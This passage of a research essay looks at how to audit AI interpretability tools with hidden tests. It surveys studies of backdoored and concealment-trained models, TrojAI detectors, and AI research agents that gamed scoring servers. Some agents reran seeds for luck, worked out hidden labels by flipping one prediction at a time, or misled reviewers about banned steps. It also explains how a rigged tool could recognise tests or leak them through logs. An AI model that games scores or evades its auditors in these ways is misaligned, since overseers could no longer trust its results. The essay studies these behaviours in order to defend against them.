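Kutsyk and Zieliński also built a tool that trains a new adapter for each model, and it scored between 61% and 81% on the French phrases whatever the settings. But it needs examples of the data used to fine-tune the model, and an auditor who supplied them would reveal the answer.

### Side effects of ordinary fine-tuning

All these tests used models trained to show a chosen behaviour. Ordinary fine-tuning also has unintended effects. For example, a company might train a model on customer-service conversations and find that it now refuses fewer harmful requests.

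In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) downloaded 213 fine-tuned versions of two public models. They sent each version 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories and had a language model score how far that version complied. They used the change from the base model's score as the answer key. They then trained adapters to report whether a model had become safer or riskier in a given category, and by how much.

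The next table shows the average of accuracy and a related score that weights rare and common answers equally. The probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations.

| Test | Always giving the commonest answer | Probe | Standard introspection adapter | New adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar categories | 39.5 | 48.5 | 51.9 | 52.1 |
| Familiar models, new categories | 30.4 | 54.1 | 49.4 | 52.3 |
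| New models, new categories | 33.7 | 36.8 | 35.3 | 41.3 |

The new adapter receives the fine-tuning update separately from the base model's computation. When both the model and the category were new, the standard adapter was barely better than always giving the most common answer, and the new adapter did modestly better.

This is good evidence that a tool can learn something about changes nobody planned. It is weaker evidence about new editing procedures, because every version came from the same broad kind of fine-tuning, with small add-on modules. As a useful precaution, Yoshida and colleagues kept each uploader's models in the same part of the data, so the adapters couldn't benefit from training on models closely related to the test models.

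### The same behaviour installed in seven ways

To isolate the effect of the procedure, researchers have to hold the behaviour fixed. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Model Organism Lottery* with three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in conversations about the military. They installed each behaviour in two models with about a billion parameters.

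Six of their seven methods fine-tune a finished model on conversations that show the behaviour, documents that describe it, or pairs of better and worse answers, with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh adds the behaviour to the preference data from the model's original training and reruns that stage, which is closer to how a developer might introduce a behaviour by accident.

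Some methods could have produced stronger behaviours, which would be easier to find, so the researchers adjusted the training until the versions showed the behaviour about equally often. Nearly all had rates within 6 percentage points of the seventh method's version.

They then tried four tools: an activation oracle, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. Minder and colleagues had used steering to make edited models' writing resemble their training data. The logit lens translates activations from the middle of the model into likely words. The Jacobian lens does this too, but also corrects for how later layers transform the activations.

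Scores varied widely among versions with the same behaviour. The seventh method gave the lowest or nearly the lowest scores for the oracle and for steering with every behaviour, but the logit lens was an exception with Italian food. Otherwise, the methods' ranking often changed with the behaviour, the tool or the base model, so a method that hid the cake facts well might not hide the submarines.

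The largest drop came from distillation, in which a clean model learns by imitating the answers of a model that already has the behaviour. The table shows how often an investigator who didn't know the behaviour identified it from the oracle's answers.

| How the model got the behaviour | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Any of the seven methods | 41.1% |
| The seventh method only | 10.8% |
| Imitating a model made by any of the seven methods | 16.3% |
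| Imitating a model trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Imitating a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Imitating a model trained on pairs of answers | 5.6% |

The imitators showed the behaviour about as often as the models they copied. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning data has an unnatural style that leaves a signature. An imitator learns from another model's normal answers, so it may pick up the behaviour without the signature.

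Adding unrelated data had no reliable effect. It lowered the score substantially in two of eight comparisons with the oracle, raised it substantially in two and made little difference in four. Minder and colleagues had found that such data made the traces of narrow fine-tuning much weaker. An auditor may still want to add it to make recognition harder, but can't assume it makes the edit harder to read.

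The versions were also generally harder to read when the researchers taught the submarine habit with newly generated examples instead of ones from existing datasets. Shuffling the examples hardly changed the scores, so the differences between methods are unlikely to be just noise. But the researchers tested shuffling only on the cake facts, which were hard to read anyway. The models were tiny by current standards, and three harmless habits may not represent behaviours such as deception.

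Two models can also show a behaviour equally strongly and still not test a tool equally well. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 of these models and found that some methods had damaged them. Two models showed the cake behaviour equally often, but one also repeated itself in ordinary conversation. Across the 19, the logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76) and conversational ability (0.61). These are only correlations in a small sample, but they mean that a tool's failure on a new family may partly reflect damage to the model.

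### How AuditBench models differ

AuditBench uses much larger models and more worrying behaviours, such as a hidden loyalty to a country or a habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues installed 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B. For each behaviour, they trained one version of the model on conversations that showed it and another on 40,000 documents that described it.

They then used two methods to train each version not to confess. The first was supervised fine-tuning on examples of evasive answers. The second added Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which penalized answers that gave the behaviour away. That made four groups of 14 models. An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses each time.

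Models trained on documents and then on evasive examples were the easiest, with an average success rate of 51.3% across the sets of tools, while those trained on conversations and then with KTO were the hardest, at 22.2%. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours, but Sheshadri and colleagues didn't match the strength of those behaviours as closely as Szablewski and colleagues did.

The training method also changed which tools were worth using. Tools that read or alter the model's internals raised the average success rate on the easiest group from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the two KTO groups, they lowered it by 3.5 and 3.8 points. In the hardest group, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chatting alone, and none did more than 2.1 points better. Tools can distract the investigator. One meant to make models more honest led them to admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed the false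 leads.

Part of this gap may be overfitting. The researchers had adjusted their tools on 12 models that covered six of the behaviours, and all 12 had learned evasion from supervised examples. KTO was therefore a held-out procedure, but it was also designed to make secrets harder to extract. The experiment can't separate the effect of the models being unfamiliar from the effect of their being harder.

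Success also depended on how well the tool fit the training method. The best tool made the model continue pieces of plain text. It succeeded 86.6% of the time on the easiest group and 82.6% on document-trained models with KTO, but helped much less with models trained on conversations, probably because document training also consists of continuing plain text. An auditor who tested the tool only on document-trained models would have greatly overestimated it.

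### Behaviours that nobody implanted

The strictest test of a tool built on edits is an ordinary model with no edit. Karvonen and colleagues ran this test and found that activation-reading tools did not help. The test's design affects how much an auditor should conclude from that result.

Their system, CHIVE, runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts and looks for surprising answers. For each one, an AI agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The code had inputs called "max" and "min". After the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30 attempts.

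Each experiment tested whether an edit to the prompt changed the behaviour. The answer was yes if the behaviour's frequency changed by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it changed by at most 15. A second AI predicted these answers from the conversation alone or with help from one of the tools. Even an overnight automated search for better ways to use the tools didn't make it more accurate.

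The tools' outputs nearly always mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected the two. A judge found an explicit statement of cause in the natural-language autoencoder's output for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

Unlike the earlier experiments, this one uses natural behaviours, and the tool has to find a cause in the prompt rather than identify a hidden trait. A tool might be poor at finding such causes and still be able to find natural traits. In a summary of the work, Karvonen and colleagues add that most of the behaviours were simpler than the ones Anthropic uses such tools for, and that more sophisticated behaviours may be easier to read from activations.

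Shenoy and colleagues came closer to separating these differences. They trained an adapter on a base model that already had one of two hidden AuditBench behaviours, and never taught the adapter to report it. The adapter named the two behaviours in 8% and 10% of its reports, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers installed the same behaviours after training the adapter.

An auditor could also use CHIVE's method. An investigation costs about $1 to $2, and the method doesn't change the weights, so a rigged tool would find no trace of editing in them. But the auditor would have to prevent the tool from running the model, because otherwise the tool could try the edited prompt and observe the answer.

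### Choosing what to hold out

A new topic is a weak test because edits made in the same way probably store different content in a similar form. Once a tool has learned to read that form, it can read almost any topic. The adapter from Goel and colleagues did very well on 100 topics absent from its training, while the introspection adapter fell from 100% to 10% on a behaviour it had probably been trained on when the settings changed. The two tools were scored differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that changing Grieg to Mahler in the *Finlandia* example would add very little.

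An edit's topic still matters somewhat. The introspection adapter had a hit rate of 100% on one behaviour and nearly 0% on another from the same collection of fine-tuned models. In longer written reports, the adapters from Yoshida and colleagues also did worse on new categories of harm than on new models. An auditor should therefore vary the topic within every family, but shouldn't count a new topic as a held-out family.

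The differences most worth holding out seem to be these:

- **What the model learned from.** Conversations, documents, pairs of answers and another model's output gave very different results. Imitating a model trained on pairs of answers is especially promising because it was so hard to read, and it costs far less than rerunning a stage of the original training.
- **When the change happened.** A behaviour added during the original training was usually harder to find than one added afterwards.
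- **What kind of thing the model learned.** A tool that reads habits may be unable to read facts, even if the same procedure installed both.
- **Whether training punished disclosure.** This matters most if the auditor is worried about models that hide their behaviour.

Changing the order of the examples seems to add little. The effect of rank is harder to judge, because it made little difference to one adapter and may have caused another to fail. Running the same procedure at two ranks gives useful variation within a family, but the two probably shouldn't count as separate families.

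No single family can represent the others, because their order of difficulty changes with the behaviour and the tool. This is another reason to audit with several families, even though passing a handful still only loosely limits the failure rate. All the methods described here are public, so a capable builder can practise on them. An auditor would need to keep secret which ones it holds out, or develop its own variant.

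Adapters also conflict with one of the defences against recognition. An adapter works only on models descended from the base model it was trained on, so the auditor can't test a finished one on a private model that the builder has never had. Instead, the builder would need to supply the training procedure. The auditor would use it to train an adapter on the private model with practice edits, then test that adapter on secret edits.

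Failure on a held-out family is a good reason not to rely on a tool for that kind of edit, but it isn't evidence of cheating. The oracle that identified only 5.6% of behaviours in one group of imitators came from honest researchers, and a rigged tool might have done no worse. The auditor can learn more by training a simple tool of its own on the same practice edits. If both tools fail on the held-out family, the family may just be hard. If the simple tool succeeds where the builder's more elaborate one fails, the auditor has reason to examine how the builder's tool works.

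## How AI agents behaved when their research was scored on hidden tests

The people who built the introspection adapters wanted them to work on unfamiliar edits. An AI builder told to raise a score might work differently. The closest evidence comes from agents that did research other than building interpretability tools and were scored on answers they couldn't see. These agents had no test models to recognize and, apart from the occasional broken rule, nothing to conceal. Their behaviour is therefore evidence about a builder that seeks a high score, but says very little about one that keeps a subject out of its tool's reports.

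### Nine agents and a scoring server

Weak-to-strong training uses a weak model's labels to train a stronger one. Researchers study it as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe a 2026 experiment at Anthropic in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. The score was the performance gap recovered:

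(A − W) / (S − W).

Here A is the accuracy of the strong model trained by the agent's method, W is the accuracy of its teacher, the weak model, and S is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. A score of 0 means the strong model was no more accurate than its teacher, and a score of 1 means the teacher's mistakes did not lower the strong model's accuracy.

The researchers removed the correct labels from the agents' workspaces. The agents sent predictions to a remote server, which returned a score, and they could submit as often as they liked. They also shared findings and code. Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

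The 0.97 is probably an overestimate for new chat data, because the agents chose among their methods by scoring them on the same test set. They also found several ways to raise the score without doing the research.

### Seeds, leaked labels and shortcuts

A number called the seed controls the random choices made in training. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, kept the one with the best score, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process. The model with the best score may actually be better, or it may just happen to do well on those test examples, and it's impossible to tell which from the score alone.

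The agents also worked out some of the hidden labels:

1. Submit a full set of predictions and note the score.
2. Change the prediction for one example and leave the rest alone.
3. If the score rises, the new answer is correct. If it falls, the old one was.

With only two possible answers, this reveals the label for certain. The agents used it on the five predictions they were least sure of. Changing one answer barely moves the score, so rounding the score, as the Ladder does, would usually have hidden the difference.

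An auditor who keeps the test models and runs the tool would block this version of the trick, because the builder can't single out an edit it has never had access to. But the builder could submit a tool that deliberately fails on every low-rank adapter. If the auditor released exact scores, the builder could tell from the drop in its score what share of the hidden edits were adapters.

Other methods used shortcuts in the data. On a maths task, the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so an agent ignored the weak teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. On a coding task, the strong model had to judge whether programs were correct. Agents worked out which programs came from the same language model and which of these groups contained more correct programs. They also wrote tests, ran the programs and used the results to determine which were correct. These methods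 predicted the labels well but were useless as weak-to-strong training. The rigged tool in the *Finlandia* example takes a similar shortcut.

Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these exploits, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. According to Anthropic's summary of the experiment, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that used exploits.

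### Submission limits and unfamiliar questions

Only a very strict limit of around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work suppressed the exploits. Under any limit loose enough to be practical, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and the same exploits appeared. An auditor may still be able to work within the strict limit. By the earlier counting argument, ten pass-or-fail results on 300 edits raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to 3.3%, while ten exact scores raise it to about 20%.

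The researchers also included out-of-distribution test questions, which differ from the training questions in source or difficulty. The maths questions came from a well-known competition instead of the training collection, while the coding questions came from the same collection as the training ones but were harder. Methods that exploited patterns in the data still did well, apparently because the new questions had the same patterns. An auditor could make the same mistake by reserving new topics for the test but making every edit to a public model that the tool has a copy of.

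Wen and colleagues concluded that researchers should test agents' methods on entirely new datasets. They applied two of the best methods from the chat task to maths and coding, adjusting settings but not the methods themselves. One scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made results worse on coding, where it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were poor.

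The researchers then used Anthropic's production training system to try one method on Claude Sonnet 4. The method estimates how likely each weak label is to be correct, then retrains the model on the corrected labels. It had scored 0.78 in the original experiment, but on Sonnet 4 it gained only half a point, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect they extracted the model's own preferences poorly, and the method depends on those preferences. One trial of one method is weak evidence either way, but it shows that a hidden-test score from small models doesn't guarantee a gain on a large one.

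### Fixes that carried over

Agents did better in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). Each team of five agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, spent up to 48 hours trying to train one of ten failures out of small models. The failures included deception, flattery, leaking private information and obeying instructions hidden in a document. The agents knew which benchmarks they were trying to improve but never saw the test questions, and one further benchmark stayed hidden throughout.

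For all ten failures, the method with the best visible score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The researchers then ran audits with Petri, a system in which an AI model invents situations likely to provoke the failure. A judge scores each response from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst. The chosen methods made the models safer in almost every comparison, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large.

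The size of the improvement varied widely. In three-turn audits, the score for obeying hidden instructions fell from 8.7 to 2.1, but the score for deception fell only from 7.5 to 5.7. A mid-ranked deception method scored well below the winner on the visible benchmarks but did just as well in the audit (5.4). The researchers checked this for only two failures, with four methods each, but in both cases mid-ranked methods already achieved most of the audit gain.

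The hidden benchmarks were also fairly similar to the visible ones. The researchers chose ones that tested the same mechanism, and for power-seeking they used new games from the same collection. They also used the hidden benchmarks to choose which methods to audit, so Petri was the only test that played no part in the selection.

### What differed

| | Wen and colleagues | Chen, Wen and Kirchner |
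|---|---|---|
| What agents submitted | A prediction for every test example | A trained model |
| What the score covered | One dataset at a time | Three to five benchmarks together |
| Checks on the methods | Researchers disqualified entries that exploited the scoring | AI monitors approved the code before each run and searched the logs afterwards |
| Later tests | Two new datasets and one production model | A hidden benchmark, audits and larger models |

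Agents that must submit a trained model can't use the label trick, because they can't change one answer and leave the others alone, but they can still rely on luck. Of 1,601 methods, the monitor flagged 39 (2.4%) as cheating, and 26 of those reran an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one flagged method was among the top three methods for its failure, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

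The number of benchmarks seems to have mattered most, and is the only difference the researchers tested directly. The overall score was the geometric mean of the gains on the visible benchmarks, so a method that did very well on two and gained nothing on a third scored zero. When a team had only one benchmark to improve on, for hidden instructions, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. On one of the two other benchmarks the team usually had, the method closed 2.0% of the gap, and on the other it widened it by 11.9%.

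A larger experiment on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, gave the same result. Three teams of eight agents each worked on a different benchmark, and all three teams raised their scores. But when the researchers tested each team's winning method on three benchmarks it had never been scored on, the average change was close to zero. Hiding the tests exposed how narrow the methods were but didn't make them broader. An auditor who wants a tool that works should therefore give the builder practice edits from several families and keep one family hidden.

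A single test set doesn't always produce a narrow method. The best weak-to-strong method came from one chat dataset and still scored 0.94 on maths. The contrast between the studies also depends partly on how success is defined. Chen, Wen and Kirchner counted a fix as carrying over if it beat an untrained model, and by that standard the best weak-to-strong method also carried over to both new datasets.

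### How far to trust a low cheating count

The 39 flagged methods are only the ones the monitor caught, so 2.4% is a minimum. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, tested how well AI monitors find cheating in 169 long records of agents' research, including work on the weak-to-strong task. A typical record had 264 commands, only one of which was part of the cheating. The best monitor scored 65 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms, and Claude Opus 4.8, which had monitored the ten-failure study, did worse. Finding the exact command is harder than deciding whether an agent cheated at all, so these scores don't mean that the monitor in the ten-failure study missed a third of the cases.

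The real rate may still have been low, because the agents had explicit rules. In *Chasing the Public Score*, by Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026), coding agents could see the answers to a public test while a private test stayed hidden, and a simulated user kept asking for a higher public score. The agents exploited the public answers in 403 of 1,326 runs, and the more capable agents did so more often. In a separate comparison, explicitly prohibiting this reduced the share of runs with exploitation from 100% to 8.3%. Li and colleagues also found that agents rarely cheated when told not to.

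An auditor should state the rules, since this takes no effort and stops much of the cheating by a builder that follows instructions. It doesn't protect against a builder that is hiding something. Even in the ten-failure study, eight of the flagged methods involved an attempt to mislead the reviewer about a banned step.

### Circuits that an agent may have remembered

An AI agent can pass a test without doing the work even if it doesn't cheat. In the 2026 paper *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.1 explain circuits, which are groups of model components that carry out a task together. For each circuit, the agent received a list of the components and some example prompts. It ran experiments on each component, described the component's role and grouped components with similar roles. Another model, GPT-5, compared the agent's descriptions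 with those published by human researchers. Across six published analyses, the agent appeared competitive with the experts.

One of the circuits completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When the researchers asked Claude about this circuit, it listed individual components and their roles without running any experiments. GPT-5 also showed signs of having memorized it. During the analysis, Claude had never mentioned recognizing the task, and most of its explanations avoided the original paper's terminology. Its answers were also imperfect, so an auditor looking for obvious recitation would have found very little.

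To test whether Claude was using the evidence, the researchers mixed real experimental results with shuffled ones. With a share *a* of noise, the agent received

(1 − a) × real result + a × shuffled result.

An agent that relied only on memory would do equally well at any level of noise. Claude's accuracy changed little up to a noise level of 0.7 and then fell sharply, so memory can't fully explain its performance. Up to that level, Claude may have been filling gaps from memory, or it may still have found the pattern through the noise. An auditor could run the same test on an analysis tool by gradually scrambling the weights. Ahmed's experiment, in which Claude still guessed CIFAR-10 from scrambled weights, was a crude version of this.

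### Swapping components

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model. One part of a head determines which earlier words it attends to (KQ), and another determines what information it passes on (OV). The test works like this:

1. Swap the KQ weights of two heads and measure how much the model's next-word probabilities change.
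2. Do the same separately with the OV weights.
3. Average the two changes to get the distance between the heads.
4. Repeat this for every pair, using 40 example prompts.
5. Check whether heads that the agent put in the same group are closer to each other than to heads in other groups.

The last step uses the silhouette score. For each head, *u* is its average distance from the other heads in its group, and *v* is its average distance from the heads in the nearest other group. The score is (v − u) / max(u, v), averaged over all heads, and ranges from −1 to 1.

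Across five tasks, random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18, and the experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, so they were better than chance but usually worse than the experts'. Results varied considerably from run to run. In four of the five tasks, groupings that scored higher tended to agree more with the published ones.

Each swap is a small edit to the model, and the agent's grouping predicts how much difference it will make. This resembles a before-and-after check, but it tests only the grouping. An agent would pass if it grouped the right heads but misdescribed what they do. It would also pass if it recited the published groups, because those score well. The test works without a published answer but does not detect memorization.

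In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used less familiar circuits to reduce the chance that agents would answer from memory. They tested agents on 84 small networks that researchers had trained to follow known programs, and left out the famous Mary-and-John task. The best agent chose the correct role, out of five, for 79% of components. On written descriptions of what the components did, the highest average score was only 0.59 out of 1.

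### Edit families that are already public

An AI builder has probably read about ROME, MEMIT and the main ways of planting behaviours by fine-tuning. If it knows a procedure, the builder can practise on it and may overfit, but it still has to read whatever new fact or habit the auditor plants. Knowing the particular edits is worse, because the builder can then supply the answers without reading them from the model.

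An investigator that had memorized AuditBench's 14 behaviours could use its ten guesses to name ten of them without examining the model, and would be right 71% of the time. The investigator with an introspection adapter was right 59% of the time.

Published edits are useful for practice and for comparing tools that don't exploit knowledge of them. A secret test needs new targets, even if the family of edits is public, and the auditor should ideally choose them after the builder's training cutoff.

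### Errors without sabotage

A builder could mislead an auditor without cheating or even knowing that anything was wrong. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, make this argument about AI agents that help to judge whether the next generation of AI is safe:

1. The judgement depends on tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which people are systematically wrong, such as deciding how much a laboratory test reveals about behaviour in use.
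2. Agents trained on people's approval will make the mistakes that people tend not to notice.
3. Reviewers may also miss errors that no human would make, or be unable to follow the agents' arguments.
4. The agents share training data and methods, so their mistakes are likely to agree, and many studies may provide much less evidence than they seem to.
5. In most fields, later experience exposes errors. Here, people might deploy a dangerous system before that happens.

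The fourth step can greatly change a conclusion. Suppose the odds that a model is safe start at 1 to 1, and each of ten studies would double them on its own. If the studies are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1. But if all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, they may be worth little more than one study, and the odds stay near 2 to 1.

A strong model gets a high score on a maths problem by picking the most common answer. This involves no attempt to deceive, and the researchers hadn't anticipated it. Claude and GPT-5 both seemed to remember the same circuit, so the judge wasn't a fully independent check on the agent. In the ten-failure study, Anthropic's models served as the researchers, the monitors, the auditor and the judge. The agents' ideas also tended to be similar, and 98% of their methods for reducing flattery took the same basic approach.

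But the researchers did find these problems, some of them by testing on new data or adding noise. That is only mild evidence against the argument, because errors that nobody noticed couldn't appear in the papers. The success of the ten-failure study doesn't refute the argument either, because Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose failures that existing benchmarks could measure, whereas Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with work that has no such measure.

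Auditing an analysis tool involves both checking answers and making judgements. An auditor can check whether the report on *Finlandia* changed from Sibelius to Grieg, and the builder can't argue that a wrong answer is right. The auditor must also judge whether such edits resemble the changes people will rely on the tool to find. If the auditor delegates that judgement to another copy of the builder's model, the tool and the test may share a blind spot, even if neither copy intends any harm.

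## Hidden tests in competitions, laboratories and regulation

Competition organizers, laboratory managers and regulators have used hidden tests on people and companies for decades. In some cases those being tested could recognize the test, and one carmaker used this to cheat for years. The closest case to an audit of analysis tools is TrojAI, a US government programme in which research teams built programs to find backdoors in neural networks.

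### TrojAI's withheld models

IARPA, a research agency that serves the US intelligence community, announced TrojAI in 2019, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe them in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report. The testers trained 19,264 models and put backdoors in about half of them. A typical round went like this:

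1. The testers trained a new batch of models and divided it into training, test and holdout sets.
2. They published the training set and said which models had backdoors.
3. Each team wrote a detector that estimates the probability that a model has a backdoor. The team packed it into a single file with all the software it needed and sent the file to NIST.
4. NIST ran the detector on the secret test set, in a virtual machine with no network connection, and published the score. Teams could submit about once every 12 hours.
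5. NIST ran the best detectors on the holdout set too, to find out whether repeated submissions had fitted them to the test set.

If NIST had sent the test models to the teams and asked for answers, people could have solved the problem by hand. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021), a paper on one of the competing detectors, reports that in the third and fourth rounds a detector had 48 hours for 288 models, or 10 minutes per model. A limit like this would also restrict a rigged tool, which may be worse at recognizing tests when it has less time to compute.

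An auditor could copy most of this arrangement but would need to restrict the logs. NIST sent logs back to the teams, which helped them fix crashes, but if a log includes anything the tool wrote, a hostile builder could use it to smuggle out descriptions of the secret models. NIST also ran detectors on a few published models on a separate server for debugging. An auditor could return full logs from a server like that and only a verdict from the real test.

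The rounds began in 2020 with image classifiers. Later ones covered text classifiers, object detectors, game-playing agents, malware detectors and language models with up to 9 billion parameters. The first triggers were coloured shapes on pictures of traffic signs. Some later shapes worked only on one kind of sign, in one position or in one colour. Other triggers tinted the whole picture, which was a problem for detectors that searched for a small patch. The testers also published fewer training models over time. The first round had 1,000, a language-model round in 2024 had 12, and some rounds had only one clean model and one with a backdoor.

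The testers sometimes left traces of their methods. One trigger for a language model was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". The phrase appeared so often in the backdoor training that the model would complete it after the word "mercury" alone, which made the trigger easy to find. The original backdoors also produced a fixed response, which the testers replaced with a change in what the model talked about. For example, the model might answer a question correctly and then advertise an invented product.

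They also trained models from random starting weights when they could afford it. Fine-tuning many models from one public source made detection much easier, because a detector could compare each model with the source, as the linear weight classifiers in these competitions did. Training large language models from scratch cost too much, so every language-model round used fine-tuned models, and an auditor will usually have to do the same.

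### How detectors fared on other rounds

NIST ran the detectors from three image rounds on the models from all three rounds. The table covers the teams that Reese and colleagues discuss by name.

| Detectors built for | Same round | Earlier rounds | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Two teams did well | None to test | Slight success at best |
| December 2020 | Two teams did well, and a third did slightly worse | One team did well on August 2020 | No team did well |
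| February 2021 | Two teams did well | One team did well on August 2020 and fairly well on December 2020 | None to test |

One team's detectors grew broader over time, which Reese and colleagues count as a success for the programme. The team improved on earlier rounds, from which it had already received training models. No detector did well on later rounds, which matter more to an auditor with a held-out family.

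NIST also compared the test and holdout scores of three teams in the February 2021 round. No team did much better on the test set than on the holdout set, so repeated submissions hadn't caused noticeable overfitting to the test models. But some detectors had overfitted to the published models. One team's early detectors did very well on those models and badly on both hidden sets. Its next version did worse on the published models but better on the hidden sets, and met the round's target.

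The strength of a backdoor can affect detection as much as its kind. In one language-model round, four detectors perfectly separated clean models from backdoored ones, but on only 12 test models. NIST then tried them on a new set that included models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. The detectors' scores varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, weaker backdoors had made little difference to most detectors. Detectors were also sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, as was one introspection adapter.

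Keeping the test models secret was enough to expose detectors that had memorized the published models. The test and holdout sets in a round contained the same kinds of model, so exposing detectors that worked only on those kinds required more varied models. The programme provides much less evidence about detectors that can recognize a test. Every model a detector received was a test, so there was no ordinary use in which it could behave differently, and the teams had nothing to gain by hiding a backdoor.

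### Clean models that raised false alarms

Detectors often reported backdoors in clean models. Many work by searching for a small change to the input that reliably produces a particular wrong answer. A poorly trained model may give that wrong answer even without a backdoor. Even a good model can have adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool it. Models also learn misleading shortcuts from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. The final report calls these weaknesses "natural trojans", because an attacker could exploit them in the same way as planted ones.

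The testers tried to reduce the confusion by making their models accurate and hard to fool. They set aside another 28,235 models that either fell short of their accuracy standard or were surplus. These choices made the correct answers clearer, but they probably also made the test models more reliable than many that people download, so a detector could raise fewer false alarms in the test than in use.

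An auditor who rejects messy models would face the same problem. The auditor also can't assume that an unedited model lacks the property they plan to add. If a tool reports that the original model flatters its users, the report may be correct.

### Reused hidden data on Kaggle

Kaggle's contests attract far more entrants than TrojAI, which had a handful of main teams. Blum and Hardt explain that Kaggle divides its hidden data into two parts. Contestants receive scores on one part throughout the contest, and scores on the other determine the final ranking. This method is simpler than the reusable holdout and protects the final ranking, but it doesn't keep the public scores accurate.

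Evidence from the contests mostly supports Bertran and colleagues' point that reuse does less harm in practice than in theory. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a history of the site's first 15 years, finds that public and private scores generally rise and fall together, though both vary considerably. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020) examines six contests in which entrants repeatedly used their own validation data to choose features and settings. It finds no substantial overfitting to that data, a result it calls somewhat surprising. One possible explanation is that entrants could tell they were overfitting when their public score dropped.

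A contest to find signs of the Higgs boson in physics data is a counterexample. It had nearly 2,000 participants, according to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020). The team that led the public ranking finished eighth in the private one. The team said it had "played" the public leaderboard by adjusting its settings semi-automatically to raise its score. Its public results had a sharp peak that was missing from the private results. Still, the top ten had similar scores, so the fall of seven places may overstate the team's drop in performance.

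There are two reasons to doubt that AI builders would show the same restraint. The first is that contestants who overfit to the public data hurt their own final ranking, while a builder rewarded for its visible score has no such reason to hold back. An auditor can give the builder a reason by basing the decision only on results the builder hasn't received, but this works only if the builder cares about the decision.

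The second is effort. The Higgs team's semi-automatic tuning was unusual, but an AI agent can tune this way continuously. The nine Claude agents in the weak-to-strong experiment used their unlimited submissions to work out hidden labels one at a time. Kaggle's record is a reason to expect little harm from an honest builder who makes a moderate number of submissions, but not from an untrusted builder.

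Kaggle's private data works because contestants get no scores on it until the competition ends. However, the public and private data come from the same test set, so a good private score doesn't show that a method will work on a different kind of problem.

### Blind samples in laboratories

Drug-testing laboratories have long distinguished between open and blind tests. In an open test, the laboratory knows that a sample is a test but not which drug it contains. In a blind test, the laboratory isn't told that the sample is a test. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that open tests usually found 90–95% accuracy among about 350 laboratories in one voluntary programme. Another programme found 94.9% accuracy among 465 laboratories. Only about half of the country's drug-screening laboratories took part in such programmes.

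These figures show how well laboratories could do when they knew they were being tested. They are weak evidence of performance on routine samples, which even honest staff might handle with less care. Under the recognition bound, a laboratory in an open test has an advantage of 1, so even a perfect score puts no limit on its errors in routine work.

Crime laboratories have had the same weakness. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2016) said that analysts in every US crime laboratory know when they are taking a proficiency test. It was announcing the expansion of its own blind programme to five sections. The centre makes mock evidence and mixes it in with real cases. It aims for test material equal to 5% of each section's output in the previous year, according to CSAFE, a forensic statistics centre. Before starting, staff studied how evidence usually reached each section so that the mock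 cases would arrive in the same way.

From 2015 to 2018, the centre submitted 973 blind samples. Its analysts completed 901 and identified only 51 of them, about 6%, as tests. If they never mistook a real case for a test, their distinguishing advantage was about 0.06. The true figure could be higher, because an analyst might suspect a test without mentioning it.

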